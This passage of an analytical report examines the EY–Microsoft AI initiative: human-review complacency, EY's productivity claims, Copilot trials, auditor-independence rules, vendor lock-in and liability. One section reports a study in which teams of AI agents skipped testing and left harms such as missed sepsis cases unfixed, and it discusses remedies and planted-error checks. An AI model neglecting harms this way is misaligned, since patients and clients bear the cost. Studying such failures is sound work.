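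The person who approves the agent's work may stop checking it. Suppose a manager approves 200 invoices a day and the agent gets 1% of them wrong. With only about two errors a day, the manager will be very tempted after a few weeks to approve every invoice without reading it. As the agent improves, errors become rarer and the manager has even less reason to pay attention.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says an organisational chart doesn't prove that oversight works. It asks for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, someone to escalate to, and a record of what happened. Even these don't show whether the reviewer is paying attention. A company can test this by adding 20 deliberately wrong invoices to the queue each month, with payment blocked. If the reviewer approves eight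 of them, the review is catching only about 60% of errors, and the company should either give the reviewer fewer invoices or stop relying on the review.

### Why teams of agents check less

Companies can also have agents check one another. EY has an interest in this because Microsoft's customer story describes a future in which people direct teams of agents that run business processes. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that such teams often act less safely than a single agent that does the whole job.

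In one experiment, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had two goals: catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't meet both, so they had to choose between missing too many cases and overspending. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the first goal. At $4,000 for each treatment and $500 for each discharge, the average cost would then be at least $1,445.

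The researchers gave the job either to one agent or to a team of nine, with a project manager dividing the work among eight programmers. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five of Anthropic's Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five points or less with the remaining two.

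A second task was to build a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A better model therefore doesn't reliably make a safer team, and a company can't predict a team's behavior by testing one agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of the gap on diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. In the sepsis task, the teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, the single agent caught about 24 percentage points more cases than the team. Once the researchers adjusted for whether the agents had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about four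 points.

This explanation is plausible but less certain than the gap itself. Another AI model labelled the agents' behaviour from their transcripts and was given the outcome of each run. This may have biased it towards finding neglect in the bad runs, even though it had to support its labels with quotations. The link was also weaker in the news task, where the agents' behaviour consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

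Several obvious remedies didn't work reliably. The researchers tried a group chat, had agents review each other's work, told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, and told every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety.

The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. In the sepsis task, teams that did both caught about 32 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams, which put them slightly ahead of the single agent. This also closed most of the gap in the news task, except with one model, whose team stayed eight points behind.

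In a third set of tests, closer to EY's business, teams of agents wrote consulting proposals for ten imaginary clients, whose requests ranged from managing factory waste to evading sanctions. With the oldest model, an AI judge rated the teams' proposals less ethical than a single agent's, but more ethical than a single agent's when the team included an independent ethics lead. The difference between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the newer models.

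All the models came from one developer, and none of the tasks involved paying invoices. The single agent is only a reference point, because its programs in the sepsis task missed fewer patients partly by spending more money, and a hospital might choose a different balance. Still, a finance department could easily recreate the conditions in which the teams did badly by having one agent read an invoice, another match it, a third assign it to a budget and a fourth prepare the payment. If a supplier bills twice for the same chairs under different invoice numbers, each agent may complete its own step correctly and leave the duplicate for another to catch.

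A client can ask the joint team whether the job needs several agents. If it does, one of them should be responsible for the whole payment and follow a short list of rules that the finance manager has approved. In the experiments, the safety lead could change anything. In a finance department, it would be wiser to let that agent stop a payment but never make one, since companies have long given those two powers to different employees.

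## EY's own results as evidence

EY and Microsoft's main argument that they can move AI into production is that EY has already done so. In May they published about a dozen figures on EY's experience, covering user numbers, staff opinions and savings in particular processes. The table groups the main ones by what they measure.

| EY's figure | What it measures | Baseline | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
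| 15% higher productivity | Unclear, perhaps time saved | Not stated | The method, the period and the people covered |
| 94% monthly and 85% weekly use of Copilot | Use | None needed | What counts as use |
| 81% report saving time | Opinion | Presumably their work before Copilot | How many people answered, and how much time they saved |
| 95% faster lead times in finance | Elapsed time in one process | The process before 2022 | The actual times before and after |
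| 37% lower costs in finance | Cost of the same process | The old process | The sum saved and the cost of building the new system |
| Up to 90% less manual work in tax | Work, in the best case | Presumably manual data entry | The average result and the error rate |
| AI agents across 160,000 audits | Coverage | None | Any effect on the audits |

Neither company explained in the announcement how EY obtained these figures. Older documents show where several came from, and the origins of two, the 15% and the 95%, change what those figures mean.

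### The 15% productivity gain

EY says it gave Copilot to 150,000 people and recorded a 15% rise in productivity. But EY (2025) had already used the 15% figure in a sales brochure the previous August, where it attributed the gain to both Copilot and EYQ, EY's in-house AI assistant. A 2025 Microsoft blog post gives the same figure, though only 100,000 EY people had Copilot at the time.

The gain therefore came from several AI tools, and EY seems to have settled on the figure before 150,000 people had Copilot. The figure stayed the same when the number of users grew by half, which suggests EY didn't repeat the measurement. By May 2026, both companies were attributing the whole gain to Copilot.

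None of these documents explains how EY arrived at 15%. It could have surveyed its staff, compared their time sheets or divided revenue by headcount, and these methods can give very different results. The brochure describes the gain as "time that's now being reinvested", so EY probably estimated the hours saved.

A 15% gain lets someone who works 40 hours a week do the same work in 34.8 hours, saving 5.2. If 150,000 people each saved that much for 46 weeks, they would save 36 million hours a year. EY says it reinvested the time in client work and learning, but its entire staff spent only 26.6 million hours on formal learning in the year to June 2026, so learning can account for only part of the saved time. EY has not said how much extra client work the rest produced.

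While 150,000 people at EY had Copilot and about 250,000 did not, EY could have measured Copilot's effect properly by comparing similar teams in the two groups. By October 2026, 381,000 people had licences, so there was hardly anyone left to compare them with. EY may have made the comparison and kept it private, but a client has no way to know.

### How much staff use Copilot, and what they think of it

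The figures on use are easier to interpret. If they apply to all 150,000 people, about 141,000 used Copilot at least once a month and 127,500 at least once a week. Microsoft also says 63% used it on three or more days a week, which would be 94,500 people. It doesn't define "use", so an employee who asks for one meeting summary in a month may count as a monthly user.

These are high numbers for office software that people can easily ignore. In an earlier interview with David Larocca, who runs one of EY's regions, Microsoft reported that nearly 70% of 9,000 EY people had adopted Copilot a year into the roll-out. The two figures may define adoption differently, but EY has clearly persuaded most of its staff to try the tool. That experience is relevant because unwillingness to adopt new tools is one of the main reasons pilots stall, though high adoption doesn't show that staff get more done.

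The survey results come closer to answering that question, but they are opinions. Microsoft says that 81% of employees reported saving time, "with 84% redirecting that time to higher-value work" and 73% improving the quality of their output. If the 84% refers only to those who saved time, it amounts to 68% of everyone who answered. Microsoft doesn't say how many people answered or how much time they saved, so the 81% could include someone who saved five minutes a week.

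People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In an experiment by Microsoft (2024), Copilot users said the tool had saved them 36 minutes, three times the measured saving of 12. If EY's 15% came from similar estimates and staff overstated their savings to the same degree, the true gain would be about 5%.

EY's research on other companies suggests another reason for caution. Its 2025 survey of 15,000 employees in 29 countries, reported in Outsourcing Today's *EY survey reveals companies are missing out*, found that 88% used AI in their daily work but only 5% used it in advanced ways, and 64% perceived an increase in their workloads. Employees' reports that Copilot saves them time on e-mail can therefore be true even if they are busier overall.

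Accenture, which is rolling out Copilot to about 743,000 people, has published even more striking numbers. It said 97% of users completed routine tasks up to 15 times faster, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft reveals how Accenture deployed Copilot to 700,000+ users at Accenture* (2026). That figure came from a self-reported survey in which only 53% reported meaningful gains in efficiency (Quartz, 2026).

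The two Accenture figures are compatible if routine tasks take up little of the working day. For example, if an employee spends 15 minutes a day writing up meeting notes and Copilot makes that 15 times faster, the employee saves 14 minutes, or about 3% of an eight-hour day.

### The finance savings began before Copilot

Microsoft's *EY transforms its global finance operations with innovative apps and AI-driven agents* (2025) shows that the 95% and 37% figures both come from one application, PowerPost, rather than from EY's finance department as a whole.

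EY's finance staff use PowerPost to enter items in the general ledger, the master record of a company's accounts. For example, if EY uses electricity in June but pays for it in July, an accountant posts an entry so that the cost appears in June.

Microsoft's *EY helps enable entry at source for a global finance process* (2022) describes how EY used to post accounting entries. The accountant prepared the entry in a spreadsheet and e-mailed it to a manager. After the manager approved it, an outside supplier checked the data, and another company's software put it into SAP, EY's accounting system. This could take more than a day or two, partly because the people involved were often in different time zones. With the new method, the accountant types the entry into PowerPost, an app that checks whether it balances, sends it to the manager and posts it after approval.

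That account dates from June 2022, before Copilot existed, and already includes the 95% reduction. EY had by then tested the app with 250 people, and Microsoft presented the 95% partly as a result and partly as a forecast for the global release. EY still reported 95% in 2025, when more than 2,000 people used the app, so it may have reused the early estimate.

The cost savings figure seems to have risen with experience. In 2022 EY expected to save more than 30%, and by 2025 Microsoft was reporting savings of more than 37%. The savings came from shorter processing times and lower fees for third-party software.

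EY later added an AI agent to PowerPost that guides employees through posting and handles large uploads. According to Microsoft, submitting 20 entries for approval might take 15 minutes in the ordinary app and less than one minute with the agent. That could be a useful saving, but it is separate from the 95%. Microsoft was therefore wrong to say in May that intelligent agents drove the faster lead times, and it doesn't mention the agent in its own explanation of the cost savings.

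A shorter lead time also doesn't necessarily mean less work. Suppose an accountant spends ten minutes preparing an entry, which then waits two days for approval and checking. If the app cuts the wait to two hours, lead time falls by about 95%, but the accountant may still spend ten minutes on the entry. EY can therefore close its monthly accounts sooner and still need as many accountants.

PowerMatch, a less prominent project, provides better evidence. EY receives about 1.5 million client payments a year and has to match each one with an invoice. Its systems used to match only 30% of them automatically. EY then built PowerMatch, which uses AI models to read payment notices and now matches and clears 80% automatically. It finds the right invoice for another 15%, which a person then clears, and staff process the remaining 5% by hand.

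Microsoft says PowerMatch saves 120,000 hours a year, although only about half of EY uses it. This is plausible. If that half handles half of EY's payments, the app clears 375,000 more payments a year without human help, which works out to 19 minutes saved per payment. Corrections to wrongly booked payments also fell by 85%, so matching apparently did not become less accurate as it got faster.

These results have a clear baseline, a countable outcome and some evidence about quality, all of which the 15% figure lacks. They are also modest for an organisation of more than 400,000 people. At 1,800 hours per person per year, 120,000 hours is a year's work for about 67 people.

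PowerPost and PowerMatch show that EY can take software from a small test into routine use. They mostly rely on ordinary automation and connections to an accounting system, with AI in a supporting role. A client with a slow finance process might get much of the same benefit without an agent.

### Less manual work in tax

EY says that software for extracting data from tax documents reduced manual work "by up to 90%". The 90% could apply to only one type of form, with much smaller reductions for the others. Microsoft says in a customer story that the software reduced manual interventions by 80%. The two figures may refer to different dates or documents.

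An intervention is a moment when a person has to step in, for instance to correct a misread number. Counting interventions can exaggerate how much work is saved, because software usually handles the easiest cases first. Suppose a batch of forms used to need 100 corrections, of which 80 took one minute each and 20 took ten minutes each, for a total of 280 minutes. If the software removes the 80 easy ones, interventions fall by 80%, but the time spent on them falls by only 29%.

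An EY specialist quoted in the story calls the accuracy "pretty amazing" and says the best form extraction elsewhere achieves only about 50%. To judge the results, a client would need EY's own error rate on comparable documents and the time EY staff spend checking them. The checking time matters because a department that checks less will report less manual work, even if more mistakes get through.

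### AI agents in EY's audits

On 7 April 2026, EY (2026) announced that it was putting AI agents into EY Canvas, the software its auditors use around the world. The claim about 160,000 audits comes from this announcement. The figure is the number of audits the system covers, and it does not measure how many auditors used an agent, what they used it for, or whether it helped.

Bacudo (2026) reports in *EY rolls out AI audit tools across global assurance* that the agents help auditors analyse data, identify risks, manage complicated tasks and look up current accounting and auditing rules. They run on Microsoft's Azure, Foundry and Fabric. EY says people will still make the audit decisions.

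Suppose a company records $2 million of sales just before midnight on the last day of its financial year. An agent could flag the timing, find the rules on when a sale counts as revenue, and list the contracts and delivery records the auditor should request. The auditor would then decide whether the sales belong in that year. EY has not published an example this detailed, so its agents may work differently.

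EY Canvas processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of accounting entries a year, an average of 8.75 million per audit. No team could read them all, so software that picks out unusual ones is valuable, but it can also create a lot of work. If the agents flagged one line in 10,000, an average audit would have 875 to investigate, which would take 146 hours at ten minutes each. The agents are useful only if they flag few harmless entries and miss few serious ones.

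CPA Practice Advisor's *EY Rolls Out Agentic AI in Assurance Across Its Global Network* reports that the April release put AI into every phase of the audit, and that EY wants agents to support the whole process by 2028. EY also planned to train all its audit and technology-risk staff during 2026.

EY says it introduced the agents partly to improve audit quality, but neither its release nor Bacudo's report gives a measured effect on quality. Although EY had tested the agents before releasing them, it could hardly have measured that effect by May. The joint announcement came only six weeks after the global roll-out, and an audit of a large company usually takes months.

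Quality is also hard to observe, because a bad audit looks like a good one until somebody discovers the error. EY could test the agents by planting known errors in old audit files and giving the files to teams with and without the agents. Regulators' inspections of finished audits would be a more independent check. The test should cover whole teams, since EY uses several agents together, and in the experiments with Claude models, groups of agents sometimes checked less than a single agent did.

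### What a controlled experiment found

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, tested Copilot far more rigorously than EY appears to have done. In 2023 and 2024, they studied 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, giving Copilot to 3,684 chosen at random while the other 3,453 worked without it. Random selection made the two groups alike on average, so any later difference between them most likely came from Copilot. The researchers also took their data from software logs, because people can misjudge their own savings.

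About 80% of the workers who received Copilot used it regularly. In the latest version of the paper, which the journal *AER: Insights* has conditionally accepted, these users spent two hours (17%) less on e-mail each week in the second half of the six-month experiment. They also worked about 20 minutes less per week outside normal hours.

An earlier version gave a saving of 3.6 hours a week, mainly because it counted fewer people as users. The researchers can directly compare only the workers who were offered Copilot with those who weren't. To estimate the effect on actual users, they divide the average difference by the share of people who count as users. The earlier version found an average saving of 1.3 hours and counted only those who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks, about 36% of the group:

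1.3 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours

This calculation treats occasional users as having saved nothing, which probably made the result too high. The latest estimate of two hours for 80% of the group implies an average of about 1.6 hours for everyone with a licence, which is the figure that matters most to an employer buying Copilot for its whole staff.

Outside e-mail, the effects were small or unclear. Time in meetings did not change significantly. In the earlier version, the researchers found that regular users finished documents with several authors about a quarter faster, but found no clear effect on documents overall. In the latest version, they detected no change in the number or kind of tasks that people did.

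*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a first report on the experiment, which then covered 56 firms, suggests why meetings did not get shorter. If Copilot takes good notes, meetings become more useful, and people may do more of their work in them. Employees can also change how they handle e-mail on their own, but they need their colleagues' cooperation to shorten meetings. Few of the participants' colleagues had Copilot at the time.

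The experiment also offers some support for EY's emphasis on change management. A worker's firm predicted their Copilot use better than how they had previously spent their workday. For example, an employee with a lot of e-mail at one firm might ignore the tool, while someone with much less at another firm used it constantly. Managers' encouragement or good training could explain the differences between firms. But the researchers didn't assign different training to different firms, so the result can't show that a consultant would increase use.

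Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, well below the 5.2 hours implied by EY's figure. EY could still be right, because the logs could not capture every benefit, EY's staff also had EYQ, and the tools have improved greatly since 2024. The experiment isn't independent either, since Microsoft helped run it, but Microsoft has an interest in large gains and little reason to publish small ones. On this evidence, a client would be unwise to budget for a 15% gain.

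### What government and research organisations found

The UK government gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in 12 departments for three months. The *M365 Copilot Experiment Findings Report* (2025) says they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% did not want to go back to working without it. For a civil servant with a 37-hour week, 26 minutes is about 6% of the working day.

The participants estimated the savings themselves, as Microsoft acknowledges in its account of the trial. If they overestimated as much as the people in Microsoft's 2024 experiment did, the real saving would be about nine minutes. The report also found that Copilot did poorly on complex, nuanced or data-heavy work, and that worries about sensitive data reduced the benefits for some users.

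Results varied a lot between jobs. Project managers reported saving more than 35 minutes a day, but tax workers reported 11, the least of any group. A government tax official and an EY tax adviser do different work, so EY's tax staff may have gained more. Still, a client whose first project is in tax should not assume it will get the average result.

Nine of the 12 departments kept their licences after the trial, and the government later expanded to 31,000 seats. This is better evidence than the survey alone, because the departments had to decide whether the tool was worth keeping. They may have valued happier staff as well as saved time.

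Another UK government evaluation was less favourable. Staff saved time on writing, but scheduling tasks took around 35 minutes longer with Copilot and generating images took about 30 minutes longer, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. Nearly a third said presentations and code reviews needed more checking. Colleagues outside the pilot noticed no change in output, and the evaluators found no evidence that productivity had risen. They could have missed a small improvement, but a 15% gain should have been easier to detect.

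Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, surveyed staff at Fraunhofer, a large German research organisation that had given Copilot to 550 people. On a scale from −3 to +3, scientists rated its usefulness at 0.42 in late 2024 and 1.09 the following spring, while administrators rated it at 0.94 and then 1.35. These mildly positive ratings fit the pattern of a tool that helps most with structured writing.

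The increase among scientists might mean that people need time to learn how to use Copilot. Microsoft also updated the tool eight times during the survey period, which may have helped. But only about 100 people responded each time, mostly different ones, so the less interested may have stopped responding.

All of these studies tested versions of Copilot from 2023 to early 2025, and today's models can do much more, so the results are a poor guide to what an AI agent could achieve in 2026. They are more useful for understanding how organisations measure AI, which depends little on the model. Enthusiastic users can still overestimate their savings, and time saved on one task can still be lost to another.

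### Why saved hours may not save money

If ten people in a company's tax department each save two hours a week on e-mail, they save 20 hours in total, or half of a full-time job. The company can't cut half a job spread across ten people, so it pays the same salaries as before. Its costs rise slightly because it also pays for Copilot.

The department may not produce more either. Suppose the team used to prepare 40 tax returns a week, and one senior adviser had just enough time to review them. With the extra hours, the team prepares 42. The adviser can still review only 40, so the backlog grows by two returns a week. Output will rise only if the adviser also works faster or the company finds a second reviewer.

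EY says it used the time it saved for client work and learning, so by its own account the 15% did not go toward cutting costs. That may have been sensible, since better-trained advisers could win more work later and clients may have received more thorough advice. But a client that wants to cut its finance budget needs a plan for turning spare hours into savings, such as leaving posts empty when people retire.

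Copilot doesn't have to save much time to be worth its price, though. At 1.6 hours a week for 46 weeks, the average employee with a licence would save about 74 hours a year. If an hour is worth $50, the company would recover the $360 licence fee if employees used about a tenth of that time productively. Training, support and checking would raise that share, but a modest gain could still justify buying licences, even though it would be a weak argument for a large consulting project.

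### Results at clients

EY and Microsoft gave no client results in May. Before the initiative, EY helped Kerry Group, a food and beverage company, introduce Copilot. Microsoft reports that Kerry automated parts of its finance work and saved employees about 80 minutes "per use case".

The value of that saving depends on how often the task comes up. Saving 80 minutes per report adds up to 16 hours a year for an employee who prepares one a month and over 300 hours for an employee who prepares one every working day, and Microsoft's figure fits either case. Ashling Sheridan, who leads data science and engineering at Kerry, found the change in culture harder than the technology, which is consistent with the evidence that the employer strongly affects use.

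Other companies may also struggle to repeat EY's results because EY is an unusual user. Most of its staff work with documents, spreadsheets and e-mail, where Copilot is most useful. EY also worked closely with Microsoft's engineers from the start. The joint teams could give clients similar access, but only while the engineers stay.

EY reports that its programmers' productivity rose fourfold after it connected coding agents to its own code and engineering standards, according to VentureBeat. Gains had levelled off before that because agents without this information produced generic code that needed a lot of rework. A client would have to build its own connections, which could take much longer than switching on the software.

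A company considering the initiative could ask EY to introduce it to a client in the same industry whose agent has been in production for at least six months. The company should ask that client what the process cost before and after the agent was introduced, how often staff correct the agent, and what the client now pays Microsoft and EY each month.

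## Auditor independence, dependence on one supplier, and liability

Some companies can't hire EY for much of this work because EY audits their accounts. An auditor checks a company's financial statements for shareholders, lenders and others who can't do so themselves. If EY had also built the software that produces the figures, it would be checking its own work.

Suppose EY designs an invoice agent that records some bills twice, overstating a company's costs by $3 million. An EY auditor who finds the mistake has to tell the client that EY's consultants caused it. EY could then lose the consulting contract and face a claim for damages. Most auditors would probably report the mistake anyway, but shareholders couldn't be sure. The auditor might also miss it by trusting a system that colleagues had designed.

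### The rules in the US and Europe

The main US rule is Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies. According to the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt its impartiality. The SEC first considers whether a relationship gives the auditor and the client a shared or conflicting interest, or has the auditor check its own work, act as a manager or employee of the client, or advocate for the client.

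The rule also specifically bars an auditor from designing or installing a system that "aggregates source data underlying the financial statements" or produces information significant to those statements, and from running the client's information system. The only exception is for work whose results are reasonably certain to stay outside the audit, and it would be hard to argue that work on invoices or payroll qualifies.

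A separate part of the rule bars an auditor from having a direct business relationship with an audit client, or an indirect one large enough to matter. The auditor may still sell the client permitted professional services and buy the client's products as an ordinary customer.

EY can't avoid this restriction through its legal structure. The SEC counts a firm's associated entities abroad as part of the firm, so EY's Indian firm can't build a finance agent for a company that EY's US firm audits. The SEC also treats the client's subsidiaries as audit clients.

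The EU's 2014 Audit Regulation similarly bars auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers from designing or installing financial IT systems for those clients. The ban applies to other firms in the auditor's network too, and it also covers the financial year before the first one audited. The UK is stricter: since 2020, its Financial Reporting Council has let auditors of such companies provide only the services on a short permitted list.

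### Three cases

A listed manufacturer that EY audits wants an agent to match invoices with orders and post them to the accounts. EY may not design or install it. Having Microsoft's engineers write the code wouldn't help if EY's consultants still decided how the matching should work. The manufacturer can hire Microsoft alone or another consulting firm. EY probably can't provide the travel-claim agent either, because travel claims become expenses in the accounts.

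If another firm audits the manufacturer, EY may build the same agent, but the manufacturer then has fewer auditors to choose from. If EY builds the agent for an EU-listed company during 2026, it could audit that company's accounts for 2028 at the earliest. Most large listed companies use one of the "Big Four" networks (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). A company that uses one as its auditor and another to build its finance systems has only two left if it wants to change auditors soon.

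Whether EY may do HR work for an audit client depends on the task. Under the US rule, EY could probably build an assistant that answers questions about parental leave. EY may not search for candidates for management jobs, run formal tests or evaluations of staff, or recommend a particular person for most jobs, so an agent that ranks applicants for management jobs would be very risky. A payroll agent would conflict with the ban on financial systems. The EU also bars auditors from redesigning a client's organisation or controlling its costs, which could rule out some of the change management that EY offers alongside the software.

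Even permitted work comes with conditions in the US. The client's audit committee, the board members who oversee the audit, must normally approve it in advance. EY may not charge an audit client a share of the savings, because the SEC bans fees that depend on results. It may not take a commission either, which presumably rules out a payment from Microsoft for each licence an audit client buys through EY. An audit client that helps EY develop a product might want a share of later sales, but that would look a lot like the PeopleSoft arrangement that got EY into trouble.

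### The PeopleSoft case

PeopleSoft sold software for HR, payroll and finance, and EY's US firm audited its accounts for 1994 to 1999. EY also used PeopleSoft's software, installed it for other companies, and sold a product based on it. The SEC's enforcement lawyers objected to the last two. *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2004) is the decision by Brenda Murray, the SEC's chief administrative law judge, on whether EY had been independent of PeopleSoft.

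Auditing PeopleSoft earned EY almost $1.7 million. Installing PeopleSoft's software for other companies earned it about $425 million between 1995 and 1999, or 250 times as much. This gave EY an obvious reason not to upset its client.

The joint product, EY/GEMS for PeopleSoft, helped companies manage the pay and taxes of employees posted abroad. EY built it with PeopleSoft's programming tools and agreed to pay PeopleSoft 15% of each licence fee, with a minimum of $300,000. PeopleSoft had a say in the price and approved the final version. EY licensed only three copies, but Murray still found a direct business relationship, because both companies stood to gain if the product sold well.

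EY argued that it had bought the tools as an ordinary customer. Murray disagreed because EY had passed the tools on to its own customers inside new software. EY also said the rules were too vague to follow. Murray pointed out that EY had promised to follow them in a 1995 court settlement.

EY had a better argument for its installation work, because the SEC had said in 1989 that it would not object if a customer signed separate contracts with the auditor and the audit client. But EY and PeopleSoft also worked together to win customers. PeopleSoft's records show that EY was involved in about 59 PeopleSoft sales over five quarters. Informal guidance circulated inside EY against making joint sales calls, running joint marketing or describing EY as an audit client's "partner". EY never formally adopted this guidance, and Murray found that much of EY's conduct went against it.

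Murray barred EY from taking on new SEC-registered audit clients for six months. EY also had to hire an independent consultant and repay $1.686 million in audit fees, according to Accounting Today's *Calif. Board Sanctions Ernst & Young*, plus $729,000 in interest, according to eWeek's *Auditor Penalized for Consulting, Auditing at PeopleSoft*. The fees and interest came to less than 0.6% of what EY had earned from installing the software, so the six-month ban was probably the more serious punishment. Carlino's *E&Y won't challenge client ban* reports that EY called the sanctions harsh but did not appeal.

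### Why it matters who audits Microsoft

EY and Microsoft now do many of the things the old guidance warned against. They call their relationship an alliance, market it jointly, send joint teams to clients and plan to develop products together. If EY audited Microsoft, the initiative would almost certainly break the US rule.

Deloitte has audited Microsoft since the 1980s, so EY is free to work with Microsoft. Millward reports a list of Microsoft's five established engineering partners, and Deloitte is the only Big Four firm missing from it, as one would expect under auditor independence rules. If Microsoft wanted to replace Deloitte with another Big Four firm, that firm would first have to end its joint business with Microsoft.

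The same rules limit EY's choice of cloud partner. EY's US firm has long audited Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, which own Microsoft's two largest cloud rivals. EY can use their services as an ordinary customer, but it could hardly run a $1 billion joint programme with either. EY may therefore work closely with Microsoft as much because of which companies it audits as because of Azure's quality.

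### Engineers in EY's audit practice

On 19 November 2026, EY's US firm announced the role of Assurance Forward Deployed Engineer in its audit practice. The role is part of the firm's $1 billion investment in talent and technology, which appears to be separate from the $1 billion joint initiative with Microsoft.

EY's other FDEs build systems for clients. In April 2026, EY began recruiting senior engineers in the UK and Ireland to "design, build, and operationalise AI" in client projects (EY, 2026). An EY job advert describes teams of FDEs working on systems for tax, finance and risk, where the independence rules are most likely to restrict the work.

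An audit engineer presumably builds tools for the auditors instead, such as an agent that searches a client's payments for duplicate invoices. If the agent finds 40 duplicates, the auditors can report them and explain which control failed. The engineer shouldn't rewrite the client's matching rule, because EY would then be auditing its own design. Leaving the agent with the client to catch future duplicates would also be a problem, since the SEC forbids auditors from performing an "ongoing monitoring function" for the companies they audit.

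Giving both kinds of engineer the same title could confuse clients. A finance director who has seen an FDE fix a broken process at another company may expect an audit engineer to do the same. EY can reduce this risk by telling each audit client, before work starts, what EY's engineers are not allowed to do.

Auditors need people with engineering skills. If a client's agents process 100,000 invoices a month, an auditor who can't test the agents or read their logs has to rely heavily on the client's account of how they work. EY's view of the skills auditors need seems to have changed during the year. In April, EY said its training was not meant to turn auditors into prompt engineers or data scientists, according to Accounting Today's *EY embeds AI agents into audits*. By August, *EY leverages AI for audit* (Cohn, 2026) was reporting that EY was turning auditors into AI developers.

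### Will EY recommend anything other than Microsoft?

EY's audits now depend on Microsoft, whose software runs the agents that EY is giving to 130,000 audit staff. EY also earns fees from installing Microsoft's products and has promised to invest in the joint initiative. A client that asks EY which technology to use should expect even an honest consultant to recommend Microsoft, because its products are the ones EY knows best.

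The PeopleSoft case shows how such an interest can affect advice. Companies often asked EY to help them choose software, and EY believed that helping with the choice improved its chance of winning the installation work. Installation could cost two to five times as much as the software, so EY could earn more from a sale than PeopleSoft did. In 1999, PeopleSoft sent EY draft rules under which it might choose another partner if a firm failed to commit to "heavily influencing a software sale". There is no public evidence that Microsoft has made a similar demand, but a client can ask EY whether it has sales targets for Microsoft products.

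Lane Shelton warned that the Frontier Company's embedded engineers install Microsoft's roadmap as the client's architecture, and the warning applies equally to the joint teams. Shelton told Foley that customers should understand this "before their next renewal, not after". Suppose a client pays Microsoft $2 million a year to run its agents, and rebuilding them on another cloud would cost $3 million. Over a three-year contract, Microsoft could raise the price by almost half before moving became cheaper, even if a rival offered the old price. Under consumption pricing, the bill can also grow with usage, without any price increase.

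Microsoft's main reply, from its commercial head, Judson Althoff, is that clients can choose among several developers' AI models, including open-source ones. But a model is easier to replace than the data connections, agent access rights and approval workflows, which in a joint project are likely to be Microsoft products.

Althoff also promised that Microsoft would not use customers' data and intellectual property to train models "in ways that commoditize what differentiates them in their industry". This wording still permits some kinds of training, so a client that wants none should have its contract prohibit it.

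EY has alliances with suppliers other than Microsoft. It has built software from SymphonyAI, which makes AI for manufacturers and other industries, into a package for handling orders and customer payments (EY, 2026). *Ernst & Young LLP taps Simpplr technology to redefine workforce change management* (2026) describes EY's use of Simpplr's AI tools for staff communications and search. But neither supplier offers a replacement for Azure.

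The strongest argument for accepting dependence on Microsoft is speed. A team that has built ten agents with Foundry will probably build the eleventh faster than it could on an unfamiliar system, and most large companies already use Microsoft's software. Making an agent easy to move also costs money. If it adds four weeks for a team of ten at $400,000 per person per year, the client pays about $300,000 more. If this work halves the $3 million cost of moving to another cloud, and the client has a 20% chance of moving, the expected saving is also $300,000, so the client would roughly break even. A client that expects to stay with Microsoft for ten years may reasonably decide against the extra work, though a credible threat to leave can help it negotiate a better price.

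### Contract terms that limit dependence

Some protections cost much less than designing the whole system to be portable. A client can ask for these before the team starts:

| Term | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| EY discloses any money, credits or sales targets from Microsoft that relate to the project | The client can judge how far to trust EY's recommendation |
| EY compares its design with at least one alternative from another supplier | The client sees what it is giving up |
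| The client owns the agent's code, instructions and test cases, or gets a permanent licence to use and change them | Another firm can take over from EY |
| The client can export its data and logs in a common format for six months after the contract ends | It has time to move |
| The team runs the test cases on a second developer's model twice a year | The client knows whether it could switch models |
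| Microsoft gives 90 days' notice before withdrawing a model | The client can test the replacement before it handles real payments |
| Microsoft limits price increases at renewal | The client is protected when moving would be too expensive |
| The client can end its contract with either company and keep the other | A dispute with EY doesn't stop the software |

A small client may struggle to get a price limit from Microsoft. The terms that bind only EY should be easier to get, because EY competes with other consulting firms for the work. If the client can get only one of these terms, it should probably choose the rights to the code and test cases, since without them another firm may have to start again.

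### Who answers for an agent's mistake

If a company's AI tax agent wrongly deducts $2 million of costs and the tax rate is 25%, the company underpays by $500,000. The tax authority will normally demand the money from the company, regardless of who built the agent, and may add interest and a penalty. At 20%, the usual US rate for careless errors, the penalty would be $100,000.

The company could then try to recover its losses from EY. It probably couldn't recover the $500,000, because it would have owed that tax anyway. The claim would mainly cover the penalty, the interest and the cost of correcting the return.

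The company's chances depend on what EY agreed to do. If EY prepared the return, it is responsible for the quality of the work whether a person or an agent made the mistake. HeplerBroom (2026), a US law firm, writes in a paper on accountants' malpractice that if a firm's safeguards fall short of its duties to clients, plaintiffs can present a security breach as "both a systems failure and a professional lapse". An adviser who filed an agent's work without checking it would probably face a similar argument. If EY only built the agent and the company's staff filed the return, EY could argue that the staff should have checked it.

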